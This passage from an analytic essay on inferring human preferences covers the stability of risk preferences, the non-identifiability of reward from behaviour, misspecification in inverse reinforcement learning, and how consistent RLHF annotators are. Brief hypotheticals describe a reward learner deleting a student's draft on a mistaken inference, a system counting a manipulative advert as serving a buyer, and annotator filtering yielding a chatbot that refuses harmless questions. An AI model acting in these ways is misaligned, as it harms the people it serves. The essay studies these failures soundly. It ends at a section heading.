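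The rule also can't produce the compromise effect, as Basu Mallik and colleagues show. Under the rule, a camera that ranks second on both price and quality gets a share halfway between those of the two extremes, so its share can't be larger than both. But 57% of people chose the middle camera. These failures show that utility with menu terms can be a testable theory if its terms are limited in advance.

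Even a good account of the current menu would not explain the results of the symbol experiments. Bavard and colleagues tested a model in which people learn each symbol's actual value and adjust only for the options in front of them when they choose. The model divides the difference between two values by their sum. This can strengthen or weaken a preference, but it can't make someone prefer the 7.5-cent symbol to the 25-cent one, and the model fitted the final choices poorly. The utility function would need to include the earlier pairs as well as the current menu. To predict someone's choices, a reward learner would then need data on which options she had previously seen together, which a record of her latest choices doesn't contain.

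## Whether preferences are stable over time and across measures

The last of latent utility's five predictions is that a person's ranking stays the same over time if nothing relevant happens. Passing the budget test in one sitting doesn't show this, because the same person could pass again next month with a different ranking. Most of the evidence on stability concerns attitudes to risk, which large surveys have covered for decades.

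Suppose three people each name the lowest sum they would accept instead of a 50% chance of winning $100. In January they say $30, $40 and $50. If they say $40, $50 and $60 in June, the average has risen but their rank order is the same. If they instead say $50, $40 and $30, the average is still $40 but the order has reversed. Two measures can also disagree on the same day, for example if the person who names the lowest sum describes herself as the most willing of the three to take risks.

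The simple latent utility model predicts that both the level and the order will stay the same over time, apart from error. It predicts less about whether different methods will agree. Someone can ski off-piste and keep her savings in the bank without being inconsistent, because skiing and investing involve different options. But economists often describe a person's attitude to monetary risk with one or two numbers, which should be similar across gambling tasks.

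### Levels during a pandemic

To see whether a large shock changes preferences, Bokern, Linde and Riedl (2021) compared people's economic preferences before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no robust difference in any of them. Risk and time preferences shifted somewhat among people hit financially by the crisis, although Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) later described such effects as weak at best.

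*Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) argues that comparisons like this miss day-to-day changes. The study asked Dutch people to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment, under 20 combinations of interest rate, delay and probability, and estimated each person's risk aversion and patience. Respondents were more cautious and more patient on days when COVID-19 hospitalisations were growing faster. A rise of 73 percentage points in the daily growth rate was associated with a fall in the median annual discount rate from 2.3% to 0.8% and a rise in median risk aversion from 1.69 to 1.77. The change in risk aversion was small compared with the differences between people, as the middle half of the sample ranged from 1.28 to 2.34.

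The data contain 2,020 sets of answers from March 2020 and only 246 from December, so most people answered on a single day. The daily changes therefore come mainly from comparing different people. When Goossens and Knoef isolated changes within the same person, neither the effect on risk aversion nor the effects on patience were significant at the 5% level, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. Simpler questions about risk and patience showed no daily change, but Goossens and Knoef think these were too coarse to detect one. Even a real change might not contradict latent utility, because news that hospitals are filling up is a good reason to save.

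Some evidence suggests that patience also drifts in quieter times. In an experiment that recorded people's decisions on seven dates over twelve weeks, models with changing time preferences fitted better than models with fixed ones. Social preferences, such as generosity and trust, may be steadier. In a study of life events, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) found that new parents took more risks in their choices and described themselves as more patient, but did not differ in their social preferences. This association doesn't show that parenthood changes preferences, since patient people may be more likely to have children.

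### The same measure at a later date

The largest study of rank order is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It combines 33 long-running surveys and experiments, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. The measures cover how willing people say they are to take risks (propensity), how often they say they do risky things (frequency), and what they choose in a task.

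| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability (95% interval) | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Whether you are generally willing to take risks | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Share of risky lotteries chosen | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.20 |

Reliability is the share of the variance between people's scores that does not come from random error. Bagaïni and colleagues separated error from real change by tracking how the correlation between two tests falls as the time between them grows. Error lowers the correlation even when the tests are close together, while real change lowers it gradually. A reliability of 0.25 means that three quarters of the variance in task scores is random. This is surprisingly low, given that most tasks combine many choices,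 while most of the self-reports consist of a single question. The tasks were less reliable even than questionnaires about people's moods.

People can give stable answers for reasons other than a stable preference. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, but smokers may keep smoking because they are addicted, and reports of risky driving depend partly on whether someone owns a car. Some self-reports are also unreliable. Frequency measures in the ethical domain had a reliability of only 0.18.

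### Different measures of the same person

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. How a person describes her attitude to risk therefore barely predicts how she will choose in a typical task.

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) examined this gap by having 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin each spend a day completing 39 measures. The tasks included choosing between lotteries and pumping up a simulated balloon, where each pump raises the possible winnings and the risk of a burst. The average correlation was 0.20 among propensity measures, 0.08 among tasks, and 0.06 between a propensity measure and a task.

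The researchers then looked for a general factor, a single score that would help explain a person's results on many measures, as general intelligence does for mental tests. They found one in the self-reports of both propensity and frequency, but it explained little or nothing in the tasks. Their full model, which also had seven narrower factors, explained 31% of the variance in the measures. The general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total.

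After six months, 109 participants repeated all the measures. The average test–retest correlation was 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks, while the correlation for the general factor was 0.85. This last figure is high partly because combining many measures reduces error, but combining several lottery tasks into one factor did not improve the correlation in the same way. The self-reports therefore seem to share something that lasts for at least six months.

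In a companion analysis, some of the same researchers focused on six tasks that paid real money. The share of people who took more risk than would maximise their average winnings ranged from none in the balloon task to 79% in a card game. Only 13% of people were cautious in all six tasks or bold in all six, compared with about 9% when each task's results were randomly shuffled between people. Correlations between people's ranks in different tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

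People's preferences remained inconsistent across tasks when modelled with prospect theory. The median λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, was 1.36 and 1.64 in two of the tasks but 0.43 in the card game, where the typical player gave gains more weight than losses. Individual estimates barely correlated across these tasks, and only 17% of people fitted the same theory of choice in all three. The researchers suggested that people may construct their risk preferences in response to each task, using different mental processes. Neither differences in numeracy nor the need to learn the odds in the balloon task explained the results.

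### Why a robust effect can measure individuals badly

These results are compatible with the successful replications of prospect theory, because an experiment can measure an average very precisely while providing little information about any one participant.

Suppose people value a 50% chance of winning $100 at $40 on average. Their true values differ with a standard deviation of $5, and random error adds a standard deviation of about $8.70. True differences therefore contribute 25 to the variance and error contributes 75, so the reliability is 25/(25 + 75) = 0.25. The total standard deviation is $10, so with 400 people the standard error of the average is 10/√400, or $0.50. The average is $10 below the gamble's expected value of $50, a gap of 20 standard errors, so almost any repetition of the experiment would also find that people are risk-averse on average.

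A participant who says $50 looks indifferent to risk, but our best guess of her true value is 40 + 0.25 × 10, or $42.50, because most of her distance from the average is probably error. If everyone's true value were exactly $40, everyone would be cautious, but the reliability would be zero because there would be no real differences between people to measure. Low reliability therefore doesn't show that an effect is absent in individuals.

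Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures*, recommend repeating each measurement and averaging the results. If errors are independent, nine repetitions of the task would raise its reliability from 0.25 to 0.75. But errors within one session may not be independent, because someone who misunderstands the instructions will make the same mistake every time.

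### How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

Defenders of stable preferences can reply that two noisy measures of the same thing will correlate weakly. If r is the observed correlation and the measures have reliabilities a and b, the correlation without error is

r / √(a × b).

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.5 can therefore show only half of their true correlation.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a way to make this correction when people answer two similar versions of each question. Each answer is the person's true score plus an error. If the errors are independent, the two answers vary together only because of the true score, so their covariance measures how much the true scores vary. When Gillen and colleagues applied their methods to repeated surveys of students at Caltech, the results of three classic experiments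 changed substantially.

*The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) applied the same correction to data from 4,282 Dutch adults, who completed four tasks with real payments and answered four questions about their willingness to take risks. The table also includes the paper's figures for the Caltech students.

| Measures compared | Correlations before correction | After correction |
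|---|---|---|
| Caltech: three tasks and one self-report | 0.13–0.47 | 0.19–0.71 |
| Netherlands: two tasks | 0.20–0.45 | 0.30–0.88 |
| Netherlands: two self-reports | 0.35–0.62 | 0.53–0.94 |
| Netherlands: a task and a self-report | 0.09–0.26 | 0.11–0.39 |

Measurement error can explain much of the disagreement between some tasks, but little of the disagreement between tasks and self-reports. Correcting for this error closes 78% of the distance to a perfect correlation at the top of the range for two tasks. For a task and a self-report, it closes only 18% at the top of the range and 2% at the bottom. Even with a corrected correlation of 0.39, the two measures share only 15% of their variance.

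The correction seems to help most when the tasks are alike. Three of the four Dutch tasks were price lists, in which people make a series of similar choices. Frey and colleagues used a much more varied set. Dividing their average correlation between tasks (0.08) by their average retest correlation (0.46) gives only about 0.17. This rough calculation suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the weak correlations between lotteries, balloon tasks and card games. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely pairs of them agreed.

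The correction treats anything that a person repeats as part of her true score, including a preference that she constructs the same way each time. A high corrected correlation between price lists is therefore compatible with both accounts of preference. The low correlations between dissimilar tasks are harder to reconcile with a single latent attitude to monetary risk.

### What people say and what they choose

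Economists have usually trusted choices with real payments more than questionnaire answers, because people can say they are willing to take risks without putting any money at stake. In these data, though, people's descriptions of themselves are more stable than their choices.

Self-reports could be stable only because people have a fixed but inaccurate image of themselves. Bokern and colleagues tested whether self-reports and tasks predict behaviour outside the experiment, mostly using official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. Each self-report was significantly associated with at least six of seven kinds of behaviour, and each task with at most three, even after the correction for error. People who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to hold investments. But in an earlier Dutch sample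 of 1,122 people, which Bokern and colleagues also discuss, neither tasks nor self-reports were significantly associated with the behaviour people reported.

People rating their own willingness to take risks can draw on years of remembered decisions, while a task records a few minutes of unfamiliar ones. Frey and colleagues suggest that this helps make self-reports consistent. Tasks may also measure how well people calculate or which shortcut they use. The stakes in the tasks may be too small to engage people, although the self-reports were consistent without any payment.

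Financial companies use self-reports to assess how much risk their clients want to take. But a client who calls herself fairly cautious has not said how much return she would give up for more safety. A system needs this information to decide whether to buy her a lottery ticket for $8. Her choice between the ticket and $8 would give direct evidence of it, but she might choose differently next month or in another task.

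## Why choices alone cannot separate preference from error

Even if the woman paid $8 for the lottery ticket every time she had the chance, a system couldn't infer from her choices whether she enjoys hoping for the $100 or overestimates her 5% chance of winning it.

This is a problem of one equation with two unknowns. Write R for her reward function, π for her policy, and p for the behavioural model, which turns what she wants into what she does and therefore includes all her mistakes. Then

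p(R) = π.

A system can observe π, but it has to find R without knowing p.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

A person steers the delivery robot down the long path, which always reaches the customer, instead of the short path, which ends in a ditch one time in ten. At the customer's door she hands over the parcel, although she could have turned back for a reward of 0. With γ at 0.8, at least three explanations fit her choices.

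| Explanation | Reward for delivery, ditch | Value of short path, long path | Value of delivering, turning back | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10, −20 | 7, 8 | 10, 0 | Takes the highest value |
| Anti-rational | −10, 20 | −7, −8 | −10, 0 | Takes the lowest value |
| No preferences | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed rule: long path, then deliver |

Suppose a courier delivers parcels. If she is rational, a system designed to help her should deliver them too. If she is anti-rational, and so chooses the opposite of what she prefers, the system should drive the parcels into ditches. If she has no preferences, it makes no difference to her what the system does.

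If we assume that she makes no errors, watching her at the door shows that she wants the parcel to arrive. Without that assumption, she could be anti-rational, wanting the parcel not to arrive and always choosing what she wants least. Watching her there or anywhere else can't rule this out, because reversing both the rewards and the way she chooses leaves every choice the same.

Opposite preferences can lead to the same choice when beliefs differ, even if nobody is perfectly anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win,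 and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is sensible in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann begin by assuming that the system has full information about how the world works and what a person would do in every possible situation. It can already predict her perfectly, so further observations would add nothing.

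Even then, her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. For any R, we can choose a behavioural model p that follows her policy π whatever the reward, so p(R) = π. The system also can't guarantee a low loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

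When many theories fit the data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether choosing the simplest explanation would give the right one here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both p and R.

No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself, because anyone who has p and R can compute π by applying one to the other. And anyone who has a program for π can turn it into a full explanation with a few extra lines, in at least three ways:

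- She does π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the simplest explanation takes a million bits, computing π from it takes another 100, and the extra lines take 200. Each of the three explanations then takes at most 1,000,300 bits, which is close to the minimum. But they are useless as accounts of what she wants. The first implies that she wants nothing, and the second implies that she wanted every mistake she ever made.

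We can't use simplicity to determine the sign of the reward either. A program in which she maximises a reward is almost the same length as one in which she minimises the negative of that reward.

The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable explanation, one that people would accept, is more complex than the three above. A reasonable explanation has to state how far each bias distorts each decision, such as how much a person's social security digits raise the price she will pay for wine, and how much for chocolate. Her policy contains only the prices. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky studied violations of the independence axiom in 1974, participants differed over which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one answer adds information that the policy doesn't contain, which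 makes the program longer.

The argument depends on this conjecture because, under the usual way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit in an explanation's length halves its probability. An advantage of 20 bits would therefore make the reasonable explanation about a million times more likely than its rivals. This objection is weaker against the argument about the sign, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" should be about equally easy to write in any ordinary programming language.

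Which explanation is simplest also depends on the language used to describe it. If the digit 0 stood for the reasonable explanation, that explanation would be the simplest, but we would have to know the answer already to design such a language. Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we also count running time, a person who does π whatever the reward still needs no more computation than π does. If we ask only for a simple reward function, we get one that is zero everywhere. If we ask only for a simple behavioural model, we get a person who wanted all her mistakes.

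All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict what people will do doesn't need to choose between them. But the argument doesn't show that they are equally believable. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that nobody could have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

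### A fixed preference with a bias, or a changing preference

The argument is based on the assumption that the person has a reward function, so it can't support latent utility over constructed preference. But the same equation explains why it is hard to tell from choices alone which account is right.

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. In a logit model, these shares correspond to differences in utility of 0.94 and −1.27. Suppose, for simplicity, that both figures describe one typical person, whose true difference in utility is d, and that each wording adds a bias b:

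0.94 = d + b(saved)
−1.27 = d + b(deaths)

These two equations have three unknowns. If d is 0.94, the wording about lives saved reveals her true preference and the other wording distorts it. If d is −1.27, the reverse is true, and if d is 0, both wordings distort it. A supporter of constructed preference would say there is no d, and she prefers different things under the two wordings. The experiment measures only the difference between the two biases, 2.21. To choose between these accounts, we need a further assumption, such as a limit on how wording can distort a choice.

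### Mistakes that choices can reveal

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences if we add some assumptions about what people want. They also argued that economists already need such assumptions to interpret choices as preferences.

Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads five times. A woman can bet on heads to win $11 or on tails to win $10 on the next toss, and she bets on tails. If she cares only about the money, she must think tails is more likely, which is a mistake because the coin is fair. But if she also enjoys winning on tails, she may have made no mistake. We can infer an error from her choice only if we assume she doesn't care which side she wins on.

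This assumption is much weaker than assuming that she is rational, and most people would accept it. But the method works best when the mistake is a false belief about something we can check. When the woman refuses an even chance of winning $180 or losing $100, she may know the odds, and no fact about the world determines how much losing $100 should matter to her.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

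Most reward learning methods avoid the impossibility result by assuming a behavioural model, such as Boltzmann rationality. The model is never exactly right, so we need to know how wrong it can be before the learned reward function becomes unreliable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for three standard models. They suppose that a learner with unlimited data finds a reward function that fits the person's policy perfectly under the assumed model. They ask when that reward function is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order.

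| Assumed model | When the best policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| She always acts optimally | Only if the model is exactly right and she uses every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | If, in every state, she takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | If the only error is in β |
| Ziebart's maximum-entropy model | Under a condition with no simple description | If the only error is in the weight on randomness |

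Suppose three paths are worth 8, 7 and 5 to the person steering the robot, but she takes them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time, perhaps because the third starts next to her desk. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts about 71%, 26% and 4%. A learner that assumes this model will still identify the best path, because she takes that one most often. But it will rank the third path above the second, so if the best path closes, it will send the robot down the third.

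Even the guarantee about the best policy fails when a bias makes someone choose the worse option more than half the time. If the woman usually buys the ticket because she overestimates the chance of winning, a learner that treats her errors as random will infer that buying is best for her.

### Small errors in the assumptions

None of the three models is robust to errors in the assumed discount factor or in the assumed effects of the person's actions on the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a reward function that is more than slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2023 that a small error would make the reward function only slightly wrong.

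Their explanation uses a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. Suppose going straight is worth 7, and consider two possible pairs of rewards for the two steps of the detour.

| Rewards for the two steps of the detour | Value of the detour if γ = 0.8 | Value of the detour if γ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 10 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 160, then −190 | 8 | 6.1 |

Someone with a discount factor of 0.8 behaves the same under either pair of rewards, so we can't tell from her choices which pair is right. The ambiguity does no harm if the system also uses 0.8, since the detour is better under both. If the system uses 0.81, the detour is better under one pair and going straight is better under the other.

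An error about how actions affect the world causes similar trouble. Suppose a floor is so slippery that a person who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they look the same on this floor. On a dry floor, where the person always goes straight right, the first function rewards the move and the second penalises it. A learner that is wrong about the floor, or about what the person believes about it, can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

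Small errors in observing behaviour can matter just as much. Under Boltzmann rationality, someone who takes the long path 51% of the time slightly prefers it, so misrecording that rate as 49% reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate grant that people may rarely be this close to indifference about everything. But excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't restore the guarantee, because large rewards such as 160 and −190 can cancel out and leave only a tiny difference between the paths.

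These are worst-case results. One bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, and the proofs don't show how often a learner would meet such a pair in practice. Most people would find rewards of 0 and 10 more plausible than 160 and −190, and a learner could have the same bias. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the failures, but it is difficult to do this without excluding the true one.

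### Simulated people with known biases

To find out how much harm a wrong model does in more typical cases, researchers would need to compare inferred rewards with true ones, but nobody has independent access to real people's true rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore chose the rewards and biases of simulated people. Some acted at random part of the time, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too optimistic, misjudged how much control they had, or gave losses extra weight.

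In one test, the learner watched each simulated person act in 20 small random environments and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. When the learner knew the type and strength of the bias, it often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. Given enough data, this happened for at least one strength of every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory. Extreme biases often made inference worse.

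Biased people's choices can reveal more about their preferences because their behaviour may vary more with what they want. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave drivers one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four, so the learner gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise, which raised the probability to about 50%. Random errors can also make choices more informative, as they do in the logit model.

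When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Suppose someone looks only four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a much larger one further away. A learner that assumes she has seen both will infer that the distant reward is worth little more to her than the nearby one. Across the random environments, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did.

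In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an approximately correct model of the person's bias was often good enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that knew the person was short-sighted but had the wrong model of short-sightedness. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems but don't contradict them, because Chan and colleagues measured average performance with a short list of possible rewards, which was unlikely to include the strange reward functions that break the guarantees. Real people have several biases at once, and probably some that nobody has described, so the simulations may make finding a close enough model look easier than it is.

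### Ways out and what they cost

The most direct way to separate preference from error is to assume a particular bias and correct for it. Researchers have built methods for people who are impatient, risk-averse or mistaken about how the world works. But the assumed bias may be the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Most of us would say she underestimated the work. A system that assumes people overvalue immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

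More accurate psychological models would make such mistakes rarer. But in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any model could remove them all, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

Another approach is to learn the behavioural model from data. Shah and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate simulated people on tasks where the reward was known, so that the network learned their biases. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the same people's behaviour on new tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. They also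 tried learning the biases and rewards together, assuming that people are close to optimal, and the network's inaccuracy again outweighed the benefits. A better network might solve this problem.

The method also requires people to plan the same way on both sets of tasks, and Shah and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption. In Oprea's experiment with boxes of money, the mirror version has a known correct value, so we could measure people's errors there and subtract them from their valuations of lotteries. That would be right if people made the same errors in both tasks, but Oprea's critics argue that many participants misunderstood the mirrors. Researchers must also know the reward in the training tasks. They can pay people for each success, but participants may also care about finishing quickly or pleasing the experimenter.

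We could also ask people what they want. The woman could tell the system that she enjoys the suspense of a lottery, or that she thought her chances were better. This would help a great deal in practice, but speaking is another action in the equation p(R) = π, so an anti-rational person would say the opposite of what she wants. The woman's words are evidence about R only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so. The participants who explained choices they had never made show that this assumption can fail.

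Evidence about how someone reached a decision goes beyond behaviour. If we could see that Alice calculated her chances from the cards and ignored Bob's confidence, we would conclude that she was playing for money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if we know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob. Identifying those parts is easy in a computer program with clearly named variables, but hard in a brain. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether particular neurons represent value.

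All these methods rely on some normative assumption, whether about which biases people have, what they want in the training tasks or how far to trust their words. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend making such assumptions explicit and as few as possible. Behaviour can't confirm these assumptions, however, and people may reject them. They matter a great deal when a system can influence the person it is learning from. If a manipulative advert makes someone buy a product, she may now want it, or the advert may have overridden what she wanted. Both explanations fit the purchase, but a system that accepts the first will count the advert as a way of giving her what she wants.

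## What human feedback data show

In most RLHF datasets, each annotator judges a pair of answers only once, so nobody can check whether she would judge them the same way again. A few recent studies test whether an annotator's judgement stays the same after a delay, with different wording, or when she gives scores instead of choosing between answers.

### Asking the same people again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

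A fixed utility with random error could produce these figures. If a person picks the answer she prefers with probability q each time, she repeats her choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. By the same calculation, q is about 0.85 for the strong preferences and 0.71 for the slight ones. This difference fits the logit model, but ten people are too few to establish it. Some may also have changed their minds in the three days.

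Annotators may be more consistent when the question is more definite. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were, then later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. This suggests that annotators can use a scale carefully, but they were rating similarity, not preference, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

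Defenders of RLHF can reply that people reliably judge clear differences in quality. The retest and agreement between experts give this some support. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, with more agreement on law and science than on the arts and daily life. But developers also need guidance on close comparisons and contested questions, which this argument doesn't cover.

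### Answers without an opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations reflect no preference. They take this idea from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

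A constructed preference is based on real considerations, even if different ones come to mind on different days, whereas a non-attitude is based on none. Ghafouri and colleagues write θ for an annotator's latent preference. It is 1 or 0 depending on which option she prefers, or ∅ if she has no preference. Her answer can depend on both θ and the circumstances of the question. A single answer can't show that θ is ∅, so the researchers look for conflicting answers and sort them into four categories.

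| Category | What the answer reflects | Scores one annotator gave the same exchange | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever came to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
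| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often a person's own scores conflict, using two public datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request is. The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had judged, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

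Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the annotator was scoring different answers, which may have deserved different scores. A broader count in the same paper gives 55% for PRISM, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people judging seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differ in meaning. For example, one request asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, which seems a sensible difference.

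The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test of description invariance because the researchers judged the two requests in each pair to be equivalent. The two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. In one pair, both requests ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one specifies that the researcher will not exploit them. For another pair, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar reassurance as a good reason for a lower harm score. Mandel raised the same kind of objection to the disease problem.

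### The 44 conflicting repeats

For a stricter test of stability, the researchers examined the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given conflicting scores to the same answer from the same model. The scores differed by an average of 35 points. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

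These shares describe only the 44 cases, which the researchers chose because the scores conflicted. The analysis shows that the same person can score the same answer very differently. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers don't report how many repeated scores agreed.

The researchers also sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this follows largely from how they defined the category. The conflicts have other possible explanations, such as a menu effect. PRISM users compare answers from different models, so someone might give a greeting a low score because another model's answer was better.

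If the answers really are random, they may do little harm. Annotators who choose at random between two friendly greetings will pick each about half the time, and a Bradley–Terry model will learn nearly equal scores for them. This is the right result when nobody cares which greeting they get. Random answers waste money and make estimates less precise, but they don't systematically favour either response.

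Averages can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected judgements about where to place adverts in chatbot answers, repeatedly split them into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half, with a reliability of about 0.97. This supports the reply that random error averages out, but a shared bias would not lower the reliability. In the disease problem, random halves of the group who read about lives saved would agree closely, as would random halves of the group who read about deaths, but the two groups would still prefer different programmes.

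### Do inconsistent annotators give milder harm ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors do lean in one direction. They divided the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points lower on average, and inconsistency correlated with harm ratings at −0.65.

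This measure compares scores for different requests on the same theme, which may differ in how harmful they are, rather than repeated ratings of the same request. Suppose two annotators both have an overall variance of 900. For five requests about self-harm, one gives scores of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first annotator's inconsistency is about 0.07 and the second's is about 1.11. If the requests range from a question about safety to a demand for encouragement, the second annotator may simply be distinguishing between them. Someone who rates almost everything on a dangerous theme as very harmful will look consistent and have a high average, which could explain part of the correlation.

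The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed account, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Some of these changes may be due to close votes and small panels. Comparing these results with panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would show how many.

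The result shows that the choice of annotators can affect a safety verdict, but not that verdicts are more accurate after filtering. If filtering mainly removes people who distinguish between mild and serious requests, it will produce a stricter chatbot that refuses more harmless questions.

### Scoring answers and choosing between them

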